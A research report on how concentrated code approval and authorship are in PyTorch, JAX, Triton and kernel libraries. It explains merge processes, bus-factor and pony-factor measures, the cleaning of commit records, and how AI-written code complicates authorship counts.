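# How Few People Approve the Code Behind Frontier AI Training: Maintainers, Reviewers and Employers in PyTorch, JAX, Triton and Kernel Libraries

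## The projects, the people who let code in, and what can go wrong

PyTorch, JAX, Triton and kernel libraries such as FlashAttention are open-source projects that developers use to train large AI models. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, but only some people in each project can accept one. An accepted change can end up in training runs at many companies, so it is useful to know how many people can accept changes and how many employers pay them.

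PyTorch is a framework, a library of Python and C++ code that sits between a researcher's description of a neural network and the chips that run it. It carries out operations on large arrays of numbers and computes gradients, the quantities used to adjust a model during training. Facebook, now Meta, released it in 2017 and transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2022. That foundation now hosts five other projects, according to *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026), and PyTorch shipped three releases in the latest quarter. Google built JAX, which does a similar job but takes a different approach. The user writes mathematical functions, and a compiler named XLA turns them into code for GPUs or Google's own TPU chips.

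Triton is a language for writing kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other accelerator. Writing fast kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, takes specialist skill, so OpenAI released Triton in 2021 to let more people write them in a language close to Python. Kernel libraries collect finished kernels. FlashAttention, which began as academic work in 2022, computes attention (the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others) without storing the full table of attention scores in the GPU's main memory. NVIDIA's CUTLASS supplies building blocks for multiplying matrices.

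### How a training run uses them

A training run uses this software in layers. The top layer is the developer's own code, which defines the model and feeds it data. The next layer may be a training library such as TorchTitan, which splits a model across many GPUs. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work at that scale on a model of about one trillion parameters. The framework is below that, and it has to find a kernel for every operation the model needs. PyTorch's compiler can try several kernels and keep the fastest. In version 2.14, which PyTorch (2026) announced in September, its options for matrix multiplications include kernels generated with CUTLASS, kernels written in Triton and PyTorch's built-in ones. NVIDIA's communication library and drivers are below the kernels, and the chip is at the bottom.

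Users rarely see the lower layers, which can change without any action on their part. PyTorch 2.2 built FlashAttention-2 into its standard attention function, roughly doubling the function's speed. Later in 2024, version 2.5 added an alternative from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which sped up the same function by default on H100 and newer GPUs (PyTorch, 2024). A researcher could have kept the same line of Python throughout while the code beneath it came first from an academic project and then from NVIDIA. PyTorch's approvers accepted both, but other people had written and checked the kernels. A headcount for PyTorch alone therefore leaves out some of the people whose judgment a training run relies on.

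It is unclear how many frontier training runs, meaning the training of the most capable models by leading developers, rely on these projects, because the developers have said little and much of it is old. OpenAI announced in January 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch. Google wrote in its first Gemini report, in December 2023, that it had trained those models with JAX and Pathways, its system for coordinating large numbers of TPUs. xAI said in November 2023 that it had built its training software on JAX, Rust and Kubernetes. A company can switch frameworks or keep a private variant without announcing either, so these statements do not establish what trained the strongest models of late 2026. Frameworks are also becoming less tied to particular hardware. At its October 2026 conference, PyTorch (2026) presented TorchTPU, a project of Google and Meta that runs PyTorch natively on TPUs,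 and TorchNeuron, which does the same for Amazon's Trainium chips.

In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Soumith Chintala (2025) announced his departure after almost eight years of leading PyTorch. He wrote that he probably had "one of the AI industry's most leveraged seats" and that "I lead the software layer that powers the entire AI industry." He put PyTorch's adoption in AI at more than 90% and said that virtually every major AI company had it in production. He gives no method for the percentage, and a farewell post is unlikely to offer a cautious estimate. "Entire" may also be too strong, since Google has teams working on JAX. Even heavily discounted, his claim implies that much of the AI industry depends on one project.

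By his own account, though, Chintala's leverage came from his taste, which he had imposed from the top, and from having every major AI company and hardware vendor on speed dial. Little of it came from approving code, so a count of approvals would miss nearly all of it. Such a count can measure the narrower power to let particular lines of code in, because those decisions leave records.

### From an author's change to a developer's copy

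GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly, and a single stalled GPU can halt the whole run. PyTorch's developers rewrote the component that handles this exchange on NVIDIA hardware. They offered the rewrite as an option in version 2.14. In version 2.15, dated 28 October 2026, they made it the default for every job that uses NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, with two ways of switching back. In its release announcement, PyTorch (2026) credits the change of default to nine pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review on the code-hosting site GitHub) by four people. Two work at Meta and wrote seven of the nine; the others work at AMD and Red Hat.

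An older Linux Foundation guide describes how a change gets into PyTorch. The author opens a pull request, software assigns likely reviewers, and automated tests run. Reviewers read the code and ask for corrections. Someone listed in a file called merge_rules then has to approve the change. If it is uncontroversial, PyTorch's governance page calls for one maintainer's approval. The author then asks a bot to merge the change, which means adding it to the project's main code. The bot places the change on top of a recent version that has passed its tests, runs all the tests again and, if they pass, merges it. At the time of the guide, this took two or three hours.

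A merged change carries a record of its approval. For example, the entry for PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized*, which changed the project's own rules, links to the pull request and names two approvers' accounts. That change also made merge_rules the authority on who the maintainers are, because it is "the file that actually defines permissions".

Merged code still has to get into a release. Every two months or so, release engineers copy the main code to a separate branch and stop adding features to it. According to PyTorch's release instructions, they then build and test a series of release candidates. Late fixes can still enter as "cherry-picks", copies of individual changes from the main code, but the release engineering team has to review each one. When a candidate is good enough, the engineers run scripts that publish it on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users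 install software, which they can do only once for each version. PyTorch's *Release 2.10 Branch Cut Postponed to 10th Dec* (2025) set a deadline of 3 December 2025 for new features in version 2.10 and a release date of 21 January 2026, which gave testers seven weeks to catch a bad change that the approvers had missed.

Triton's code reaches PyTorch users by a shortcut through this process. PyTorch pins Triton to an exact version, so later changes do not arrive until someone updates the pin. The release instructions require that update at least a week before the release branch is cut. One small pull request therefore brings in months of work that Triton's own approvers accepted. Whoever approves it is in practice trusting the Triton team's reviews, since nobody could reread all the code behind the new version.

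At the far end, a careful AI developer pins PyTorch in the same way, tests each new version before adopting it, and may add private changes. Pinning gives others time to find problems first, but it also delays fixes. Facebook, by contrast, ran its infrastructure directly from the newest PyTorch code, Edward Yang (2021) wrote in *The PyTorch open source process*. The company preferred this to large periodic imports, which had been difficult. The arrangement also meant that only Facebook employees could complete a merge, whoever had approved the change. At a company that works this way, an approver's mistake has its first consequences in far less than seven weeks.

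It helps to keep the roles in this process apart, even though one person often holds several.

- The **author** writes the change and needs no special permission.
- A **reviewer** reads it and comments. Anybody can, and the comments may improve the code a great deal without counting towards acceptance.
- An **approver** is a person whose approval satisfies the project's rule for accepting a change.
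- The **merger** is the person or program that adds the change to the main code. In PyTorch that is normally the bot, so a count of merging accounts would tell us almost nothing about who decides.
- A **repository administrator** controls who has access and which rules GitHub enforces. PyTorch's core maintainers hold this power over the project's whole GitHub organisation. An administrator could loosen a rule or grant access to a new account without ever appearing in a review.

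"Maintainer" is a looser term, meaning anyone a project lists as responsible for all or part of its code. Most maintainers can approve changes, but the lists can be out of date. The Linux Foundation's guide warns that PyTorch's contacts page was sometimes outdated and did not match the other places where names were kept. Release engineers, who build and upload the packages, could in principle ship something other than the code that the approvers saw.

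Projects tend to publish how many people wrote their code. PyTorch reports that version 2.15 contains 3,117 commits (individual recorded changes) from 583 contributors, or more than 50 commits a day over the eight weeks since the previous release. The number of people who approved those commits is harder to find, but it matters more for most of what can go wrong.

### Three things that can go wrong

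When maintainers leave, they take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down. The PyTorch (2019) list of maintainers, last updated in March 2026, names seven current and twelve emeritus maintainers for distributed training, the code that spreads a model across GPUs. One can fairly read this turnover as fragility or as proof that the module has replaced its people before. A maintainer who leaves an employer can stay on the project, because PyTorch gives maintainer status to the individual, who keeps it after changing jobs. Nikita Shulga, for example, is listed as a maintainer of the build and testing system, and the announcement of version 2.14 credits him with several changes under the name of his employer, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

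An approver can also let in something harmful. An attacker might steal the approver's account, or the approver might be deceived, pressured or just tired. Where one approval is enough, a thief can submit a change from a throwaway account and approve it with the stolen one. Automated tests offer limited protection, because they check only for failures that somebody thought of. PyTorch's maintenance releases accept fixes for "silent correctness" bugs, in which a program runs normally but produces wrong numbers. Honest reviewers already miss such bugs when they are accidental, and an attacker would also try to hide a deliberate one. A patient attacker might even earn the role of approver. For its build and testing module, PyTorch (2026) requires a candidate to have six merged commits, at least one of them recent, and the support of at least three current maintainers, with no objections. Six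 commits is a low requirement, so the main barrier is the vote.

Another risk is that an employer changes its mind. PyTorch's governance page says that companies have no reserved seats and cannot buy their way into technical decisions, but a company can stop paying people to work on the project or have them work only on what it needs. Chintala's post shows how much can depend on a few executives. He thanks Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Schroepfer for believing that open-sourcing was sound business strategy, and says that PyTorch would not have happened without them. Days after he posted it, SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025) reported that Meta's chief AI scientist was also leaving, following a restructuring that had changed whom he reported to. The episode shows how quickly a large sponsor can rearrange its AI work, but it isn't evidence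 that PyTorch lost support, because LeCun worked in research and PyTorch's leadership sat in Meta's infrastructure organisation.

Adding approvers makes a project easier to sustain but gives an attacker more accounts to try. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year and a 1% chance of losing control of their account, all independently. With two approvers, the chance that both leave is 0.2², or 4%, and the chance that an attacker gets at least one account is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. With ten approvers, the chance that all of them leave falls to 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, while the chance of at least one stolen account rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A real project would be in trouble long before its last approver left, so these figures understate the risk from departures for large teams, though adding approvers still reduces that risk.

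A project can change the number of approvals it requires as well as the size of the group. If every change needed two approvals, an attacker would have to control two of the ten accounts, and the chance of that is about 0.4% on the same assumptions. But every change would then have to wait for two busy people.

This arithmetic does not cover an employer's decision, which affects everyone on its payroll at once. If all ten approvers work for one company, and it has a 5% chance of disbanding the team in any year, the chance of losing the whole group that year is at least 5%, even if the company hires ten more. If the ten are split between two companies that decide independently, each with the same 5% chance, the chance that both disband their teams in the same year is 0.25%, but the attacker still has the same ten accounts to try.

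## Measures of how few people wrote a codebase

The arithmetic on departures and stolen accounts treated approvers as interchangeable, but in most open-source projects a few people do far more than the rest. PyTorch's count of 583 contributors to version 2.15 gives someone who corrected one comment the same weight as someone who wrote a hundred commits. Researchers have proposed several measures that account for this difference. Nearly all of them start from authorship, because Git, the version-control system these projects use, stores an author's name with every commit. Approvals take more work to collect, but some of the same calculations can be applied to them.

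### The bus factor

The bus factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. Python raised this concern in 1994, when an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told Python's mailing list about a meeting on whether to use the language. The main objection had been its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum, and people wanted to know whether Python would survive if he disappeared.

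An algorithm that estimates the bus factor, also called the truck factor, needs a proxy for trouble that has not happened yet. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) treats a project as being in trouble once more than half of its source files have no author left.

It starts by listing the source files in the latest version of the code, leaving out documentation, examples and third-party libraries. It merges duplicate identities and traces the history of each file, including any changes of name. Then it gives each developer a score, the degree of authorship, for every file they have changed:

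degree of authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments by other researchers on other systems. Creating a file adds as much to the score as 6.7 later changes. Other people's changes lower the score only slowly because of the logarithm.

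A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and also more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file. Suppose one person created a file and has made five changes to it, and a second person has made ten. The creator scores 4.44 and the second person 4.36, so both are authors. If the creator makes no more changes, they stop counting as an author only when the second person reaches 19 changes. The minimum of 3.293 excludes people who were only briefly involved. If others have changed a file 99 times, someone who did not create it needs ten changes to qualify.

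Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files from six popular projects. They compared the authors the algorithm picked with a ranking of developers by the number of lines each was the last to modify. Of those authors, 64% ranked first and 91% ranked in the top three.

In the last step, the algorithm removes the developer who is an author of the most files and checks what share of the files still has at least one author. It repeats this until the share falls below 50%, and the number of people removed is the bus factor. In a project of ten files, for example, one developer might be an author of files 1 to 6, another of files 4 to 8 and a third of files 8 to 10. Removing the first developer leaves files 1 to 3 without an author, so 70% of the files still have one. Removing the second leaves only files 8 to 10 with an author, which is 30%, so the bus factor is 2.

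This is a greedy method, meaning it always takes the largest next step and never goes back, so it can remove more people than necessary and overstate the true minimum. An earlier algorithm avoided this by trying every combination of developers, but it could not handle projects with more than about 30 people.

Avelino and colleagues ran their algorithm on 133 popular GitHub projects. The bus factor was 1 for 45 of them and 2 for another 42, so about two-thirds had a bus factor of two or less. Linux, counted without its device drivers, had the highest at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a package manager for Macs, had a bus factor of 2, but this rose to 250 when the count included its thousands of installation recipes, which outsiders can contribute.

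They then surveyed the developers by opening a public issue in 114 of the projects, and obtained usable answers from 62. In 84% of the valid answers (49 of 58), developers agreed or partly agreed that the people the algorithm had removed were the main developers. Only 53% (30 of 57) agreed or partly agreed that the project would be in trouble without those people, and more disagreed (27) than fully agreed (24). The algorithm seems to be good at finding the main authors, but the survey gives only weak support for the idea that a project cannot do without them.

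Homebrew-cask's main author had already left, but a developer there reported that the project was not in trouble. PocketHub had also lost its only main author and was almost inactive. An IPython developer answered that the people on the list were paid to work on the project, which would hire replacements if they left. Hiring replacements would depend on the employer continuing to fund the work.

The developers also criticized the method for giving too much credit to people who created files long ago and have since moved on. They said it treats all files as equally important and counts the loss of an author as damage even when the file is so stable that nobody is likely to need its author again.

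*Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of several bus-factor algorithms on 35 open-source projects. Avelino's did slightly better than the others, but all of them did worse on projects with a high bus factor, which is a further problem for measuring projects as large as PyTorch.

The algorithms can also disagree widely about a small project. In *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, Lisan and Norris (2024) tested two alternatives to Avelino's algorithm on Hypre, a library of numerical solvers with 34 contributors. The first counts everyone who has made at least half of an average share of the changes. It gave 5 when it measured changes in commits, 10 in lines and 12 by how different the new text was from the old. The second removes random groups of people, in increasing sizes, until at least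 half of the files are abandoned. It gave 29, but Lisan and Norris tried only ten random groups of each size, where the algorithm's inventors had tried 1,000, so they could easily have missed a smaller group whose departure would have left half of the files abandoned. Hypre's developers put the number of key people at 17 and thought the project could lose three of them.

### Measures that need only shares

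The bus factor requires the full history of every file. Three simpler measures need only each person's share of the work.

The pony factor is the smallest number of people who together made at least half of the contributions. Daniel Gruno of the Apache Software Foundation published it in 2015. His version counted only the previous two years of work, according to Bitergia's *The pony factor metric of the month november 2022* (2022). The Development Distribution Score is one minus the top committer's share of commits, so it is 0 when one person does everything and approaches 1 as the largest share shrinks. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / moontoast/math committers* gives a score of 0.25 for a small library in which one person made six of the eight commits. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

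Suppose that six people made 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5% of a project's commits.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony factor | 50% is already half | 1 | How few people did half of the work? |
| Development Distribution Score | 1 − 0.50 | 0.50 | How much of the work did everyone but the top committer do? |
| Effective number | 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) | about 3.2 | How many equally active people would give the same concentration? |

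The pony factor is 1 here only because the definition says "at least half". With "more than half" it would be 2. *Contribution-Based Firing of Developers?* (Orrei, Raglianti and colleagues, 2023) uses one version in its formula and the other in its text. Shares of exactly half are rare in real projects, but the pony factor also jumps whenever a share crosses 50%. If the top committer's share fell to 49% and the second person's rose to 21%, the pony factor would go from 1 to 2, while the score would rise only to 0.51 and the effective number would still be about 3.2.

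The Development Distribution Score has a different weakness. It ignores how work is divided among everyone except the top contributor. The score is 0.50 both for two equal partners and for a project in which one person does half the work and fifty others do 1% each. The effective number is 2 for the partners and 3.9 for the larger group. When one person does half the work, the effective number cannot exceed 4, however many others take part.

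None of these measures accounts for who worked on what. If ten people each made a tenth of the commits, the pony factor would be 5 and the effective number 10, which looks healthy. But if each of them worked in a separate folder, any single departure would leave a folder that nobody remaining had ever changed. The bus factor is little better here. With folders of equal size, Avelino's algorithm would give 6, because it counts how many people must leave before more than half of the files have lost their authors.

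The names of these measures are also confusing. The *Contributor Absence Factor* from CHAOSS, a project that standardises measures of open-source communities, is the same calculation as the pony factor. CHAOSS used to call it the "Bus Factor", so a dashboard that shows a bus factor may be showing a much simpler measure than Avelino's. CHAOSS suggests applying the calculation to issues, comments or documentation as well as commits. One could also apply it to approvals, using each person's review share, the fraction of merged changes that they approved.

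### Pony factors in practice

Orrei and colleagues calculated the pony factor for 1,011 GitHub projects, each with more than 100 authors and 1,000 commits. Most projects had a pony factor of one or two (median 2, mean 3.42). On average, the people counted in the pony factor were about 1.2% of a project's contributors.

The unit of measurement made a large difference to the pony factor. Prebid.js, an advertising library to which many developers have added small adapters, had a pony factor of 82 by commits but 10 by lines changed. Orrei and colleagues also tried discounting old work according to a formula for how people forget, which gave Prebid.js a pony factor of 3. Across the whole sample, discounting lowered the pony factor of 449 projects, raised it for 119 and left the rest unchanged.

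Orrei and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers prove little. Reformatting a file counts as changing every line in it. In Apache Drill, a database tool written mostly in Java, one developer did not count towards the overall pony factor but was clearly a key author of the C++ code. The same could easily happen in PyTorch, which contains both Python and C++ code. The researchers also had no independent list of key developers to check their results against.

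In *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* (2026), Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues repeated the study on 80 larger projects. They took 72 from GitHub, the three with the most code for each combination of six programming languages and four periods of creation, and added eight older projects, including Linux and the text editor Emacs. They credited each line of the current code to the person who last changed it, rather than counting commits. By this measure, 42 of the 80 projects (52.5%) had a pony factor of three or less. At the high end, the browser Chromium had 263 and Linux 360.

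They also measured almost 400,000 folders within the projects. In 82% of them, one person had written at least half of the lines. In most of the long-lived projects, this was true of over 80% of folders. Emacs, for instance, has a pony factor of 9 overall, but 1 in the folder that holds its Java port and in most of its official documentation.

The median file or folder had 53 lines, and at least half of the folders directly contained no more than three files or subfolders. It is not alarming for one person to have written most of something that small. Work by larger groups was also more common near the top of a project's folder tree. The results therefore do not show that four-fifths of the important components depend on one person. But the Emacs example shows that a project can have a respectable overall figure and still contain parts that only one person has written, and a frontier developer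 may depend on such a part.

The sample includes the machine-learning framework PyTorch and the numerical libraries NumPy and pandas. Pilone and colleagues give no separate figure for PyTorch, but in each of the 80 projects, at least 63% of the files and at least 48% of the folders had a single person who had written at least half of the lines. These minimums must therefore apply to PyTorch, even though each release has hundreds of contributors.

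### Authorship is a weak proxy for knowledge

When someone leaves, a project loses what they knew, which is not the same as what they wrote. *The curl bus factor* (2017), a post by the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, points out that people who commit changes probably know something about the code, but that not committing changes doesn't show that someone knows nothing about it.

In the comparison on 35 projects, about a third had key engineers who contributed mainly in ways the repository did not capture. When researchers asked how these people had contributed, the answers included code reviews, documentation and social interactions.

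Jabrayilzade and colleagues asked 269 engineers to rank the ways in which knowledge about a project arises and spreads. On a scale where an item that everyone ranked first would score 1, commits scored 0.56, code reviews 0.40, issues 0.32 and direct messages 0.14. Reviews came second, which suggests that counts of authors leave out much of what a project's approvers know. A maintainer who reads hundreds of changes a year but writes few may have no authorship score for most of the files they understand.

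The researchers then extended the degree of authorship. A review counts half as much as a commit, and meetings also count if the person who made a change attended them within a week of making it. All of this knowledge loses half its value in about five months. The algorithm then removes people the same way Avelino's does.

They tested it on 13 projects at JetBrains, the software company where some of them worked, by comparing its results with the bus factors that engineers on those projects had estimated. Its average error was 5.46 people, against 5.80 for Avelino's algorithm. That is a small gain for a lot of extra data, but the test was not a fair trial of the idea. Only 14 engineers took part, and on seven of the eight projects where engineers also named the key people, the two algorithms produced identical lists, mainly because there was little review data to use. Adding reviews could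 make more difference for PyTorch, where every change leaves a record of its approval, but no published evidence shows that it makes the estimate much more accurate.

The survey also casts doubt on Avelino's algorithm, which stops when more than 50% of a project's files have no author. Most of the engineers believed that a project would be in trouble before even 20% of its files had lost their authors. If they are right, the algorithm makes projects look safer than they are.

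### When AI writes the code

All of these measures assume that the person named on a commit worked out what the code does. That was never entirely true, since programmers have always copied snippets they did not fully understand, and AI tools have made it much less true.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) tried to estimate the effect. They searched GitHub for source files containing links to shared ChatGPT conversations and compared the code in each conversation with the lines the developer added in the same commit. Among 1,672 pairs of files and conversations with matching lines, the share of copied code averaged 39%.

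They then ran a simulation on 24 of the most popular projects on GitHub. For each developer, they picked between 10% and 50% of the files at random and removed credit for 39% of the lines the developer had added to them. They recalculated the bus factor with a variant of Avelino's algorithm, which scores people by lines added, time since their last commit, file size and who created the file. Testing five levels of AI use on each project gave 120 results. The bus factor changed in 87 of them and fell in 86 of those, with a median drop of two people. TensorFlow, Google's older machine-learning framework, went from 149 to 144 at the highest level.

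The direction of the change is unsurprising because Cury and Avelino assumed that people learn less from code they copy, and their simulation takes credit away from those people. The size of the change is more informative, and it is modest for most projects. However, the 39% comes from people who pasted code from a chat window and left a link to the conversation, mostly in small personal projects. Coding agents can now write an entire code change, and we can learn little from the simulation about projects where agents write most of the code.

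The starting values are at least as troubling as the changes. Avelino and colleagues found a bus factor of 9 for the web framework Rails in 2015, whereas the newer variant gives 455. For Linux the figures are 57 and 604, although the earlier one left out drivers. Both projects have gained contributors since, but it is hard to believe that Rails has become fifty times more resilient, so the new way of scoring authors probably explains most of the difference, which is far larger than a drop of two people.

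Wheeler (2026) goes further in *The Substrate Collapse*, arguing that AI-generated code has made all of these measures invalid. Writing code used to force people to understand it at least briefly, but someone who merges an agent's code may have studied it, skimmed it or not read it at all, and the commit record looks the same in each case. Wheeler therefore thinks that reweighting the record cannot repair the measures, and that a replacement would have to test understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict how the system will behave. He offers no new data, but makes the testable prediction that teams with a high bus factor and poor understanding will struggle to resolve failures in ways that the bus factor does not predict.

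He is right that the commit record alone cannot separate these cases. But authorship may still have some connection with knowledge, and there is some evidence that people stay involved with code that agents wrote. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of 2,070 later modifications to such code, or 83.7% after reclassifying commits that name an agent as co-author. Someone who changes a piece of code presumably learns something about it. However, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents worked more independently.

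Both percentages depend on agents leaving a trace. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, labels its commits by default, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), but not every agent does. *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* (2026) describes agents that work through a person's own account at plausible hours, which no bot filter will catch. Agents may therefore also have made some of the "human" modifications. The same article notes that a pony factor of 1 can mean one engaged maintainer, or one who left long ago and whose account still merges changes automatically.

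Approval records avoid part of this problem because they show who let a change in, whether or not that person understood it. But they can also be misleading when a maintainer tells an agent to write a change. If the agent submits it under the maintainer's account, the maintainer appears to be merging their own work without a second reader. If the agent submits it under its own account, the maintainer's approval looks like an independent review, even though the same person read the same code in both cases.

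## Cleaning commit and review records before counting

AI agents are the newest reason the name on a commit can mislead. The raw records of these projects also contain programs that commit under their own names, people who appear as two or three different contributors, and merged changes that GitHub shows only as closed. Missing these can make a count of PyTorch's merged changes almost thirty times too low.

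The June 2026 record for PyTorch at ecosyste.ms, a service that compiles statistics on open-source projects, has examples of all three. It lists 105,518 commits by 6,318 committers and gives a Development Distribution Score of 0.949. But the top committer is a merge bot, PyTorch MergeBot, with 5,334 commits. The score is 1 − 5,334/105,518, which is the share of commits from everyone except that bot.

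A usable count takes five steps:

1. Choose a time window.
2. Remove the bots.
3. Merge identities that belong to the same person.
4. Find the true author of commits that a program copied or that combine several people's work.
5. Decide how to credit AI agents.

Analysts should remove bots from the records before merging identities, because an address that a bot uses on behalf of several people can make them all look like one person.

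### The window and the bots

A count over a project's whole life gives full credit to people who stopped contributing years ago, while a count over a few weeks mostly shows who was finishing a large feature. For PyTorch, a year is a reasonable compromise. It covers about six releases and leaves out inactive committers, since only about 1,350 of the 6,318 were active in the past year. Identifying who understands the older code would take a longer window. For any window, the merge date is the one to use, because Git also records when the author made the change, which can be months earlier.

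Even a single year of commits can mix different kinds of work. In his December 2025 blog post *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, Edward Yang (ezyang, 2025) wrote that he had recently been submitting and reviewing many PyTorch changes written with substantial AI help. Earlier that year, he had found such code too sloppy for a production codebase. In a window that runs to June 2026, an early commit may therefore represent more human work than a late one.

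The next step is to remove commits made by bots. The merge bot has 5,334 commits, and PyTorch UpdateBot, which updates pinned versions and lists of tests, has 513. Removing both leaves 99,671 commits. Some of these may come from less active bots, since the record lists only the 30 most active identities.

ecosyste.ms appears to count commits by author, which would explain why it shows only 5,334 for the merge bot, even though the bot handles nearly every change to PyTorch. Git records a commit's author separately from whoever added it to the history, and when the bot merges a change, it enters the contributor as the author. The commits in the bot's own name are probably mostly reverts, which undo earlier changes at somebody's request. A revert and the change it undoes cancel out, so a count of authors should leave out both, but a count of approvals should keep the original change because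 somebody approved it.

The bots' share of PyTorch commits has grown. Osborne, Ye and colleagues removed 919 bot commits, 1.78% of the total, from PyTorch's history up to September 2022 in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). By June 2026 the two bots above accounted for 5.5%.

This growth also distorts the past year's score of 0.889, which means the top committer made about 11% of the year's 17,009 commits, or roughly 1,890. In the record, only the merge bot and one of Yang's identities have ever made that many commits, and Yang's identity took many years to reach 1,925. The top committer of the past year is therefore almost certainly the merge bot again. The score is more likely to have fallen from 0.949 to 0.889 because the bot reverted more changes than because PyTorch came to depend more on one person.

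### One person under several names

Edward Yang appears once with 1,925 commits and again, as Edward Z. Yang, with 1,352. Nikita Shulga appears three times, with 1,202, 1,112 and 556. Much of this duplication probably comes from Facebook's change of name to Meta, which gave its engineers new email addresses, because Git identifies people only by the name and email address in their settings. Combining the entries gives Yang 3,277 commits and Shulga 2,870.

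| Stage of cleaning | Commits counted | Top committer | Top share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 105,518 | PyTorch MergeBot (5,334) | 5.1% | 0.949 |
| Two bots removed | 99,671 | Edward Yang, one identity (1,925) | 1.9% | 0.981 |
| Identities merged | 99,671 | Edward Yang, both identities (3,277) | 3.3% | 0.967 |

Removing bots makes the project look less concentrated, but merging each person's identities makes it look more concentrated, so removing bots alone would overstate how widely the work is spread. After both steps, Yang has 3.3% of the human commits, Shulga 2.9%, Richard Zou 1.5%, a contributor listed as cyy 1.3% and Animesh Jain 1.1%. Shulga's largest single identity ranked fifth among the humans, and merging his identities moves him to second.

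The 30 named identities belong to two bots and 25 people. Those 25 people made 23% of the human commits, and the one with the fewest made 495. If nobody outside the group made more than that, the pony factor over PyTorch's whole history is at least 80, and the effective number is between about 140 and 300. The other 6,288 identities surely include more duplicates, which would lower these figures somewhat. Even so, PyTorch is far from depending on two or three people to write its code.

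Thousands of identities are too many to match by eye, so Osborne and colleagues linked every name in the history to every email address that had appeared with it, then treated each connected group as one person. This reduced PyTorch's contributor count as of September 2022 by 11%, from 3,434 to 3,058. Three reviewers checked the result and found six errors.

The method would join Shulga's three identities because they share a name. It would join Yang's two only if some commit pairs one version of his name with the address that usually goes with the other. It can also join different people by mistake. In *[pull] main from triton-lang:main* (2025), a pull request that a bot keeps updated with Triton's latest commits, one commit from spring 2026 credits a co-author called "root", the standard name of the administrator account on a Linux machine. Matching by name would merge everyone who committed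 from such an account. GitHub accounts are a safer link, because an account normally stays the same when its owner changes employer or address.

### Commits that hide their author

Google engineers' changes to JAX pass through the company's internal repository, and a program copies them to GitHub. In an older ecosyste.ms record for google/jax, the project's former address, bots reportedly opened 3,201 of 5,209 pull requests, or 61%. That figure still needs checking against GitHub. If it is right, removing every bot, the rule that worked for PyTorch, would discard all of those pull requests. Many of them probably contain Google engineers' work, so JAX would look much more dependent on outsiders than it is.

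The effect was large for Google's TensorFlow. Osborne and colleagues removed 38,503 bot commits from it, 28.2% of the total, compared with less than 2% for PyTorch. They found that Google had made 85% of the remaining commits. If some of the removed commits were copies of Google engineers' work, Google's true share was higher.

Before removing a bot, one has to check whether it generates its own changes or copies changes that people wrote. For a copied change, the real author may be in the commit's author field or in a line of the message. If neither gives a name, the best entry is "unknown person at Google", which keeps the commit in the company's total without counting all such commits as the work of one engineer.

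Projects often squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it. If three people wrote a dozen commits, the combined commit has a single author, and the other two people appear, at best, in "Co-authored-by" lines at the end of the message. Anyone counting contributions has to read those lines and divide the credit.

PyTorch's maintainers also finish work that outsiders started, which can shift credit to either party. ezyang (2026), in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, advises maintainers who like the core of an outside change to take it over, have a coding agent make the remaining corrections, and merge it through a new pull request from their own account. He would credit the original author as far as possible, but says GitHub's technical limits make full credit difficult. In a project that requires one maintainer's approval, he would not ask a second maintainer to approve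 these pull requests. The record could then show a maintainer as the author of an outsider's idea, with no separate approver.

The opposite happens with the tool that *mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes. Once a maintainer has approved an outside pull request, the tool monitors the automated tests and calls Anthropic's Claude when one fails. Claude can add commits to the pull request. In one case, Claude spent about four minutes on a failed test and a formatting complaint, corrected two files and pushed the changes without involving the contributor. A person still has to order the merge. But the maintainer approved the pull request before Claude changed it, and if the final commit names only the contributor, the contributor gets credit for Claude's changes.

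### Why thousands of merged changes look unmerged

Computing review shares requires a list of merged changes. The ecosyste.ms record contains 44,850 PyTorch pull requests and lists only 623 as merged, although 18,337 carry the label "Merged".

GitHub gives a pull request the status "merged" when its commits reach the main code in the usual way, for instance when somebody presses GitHub's merge button. PyTorch's bot instead adds a new commit to the main code and closes the pull request. GitHub then shows the pull request as "closed", the same status it gives to a change that a maintainer rejected. The label is used to distinguish merged pull requests from rejected ones.

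This confuses people too. In the forum thread *Pull Request closed after approval*, a first-time contributor asked why PyTorch had closed a small correction that a maintainer had approved, and learned that it was already in the main code. Bedard (2022), in *[git-webkit] Merged PRs are closed*, reported the same problem for WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser.

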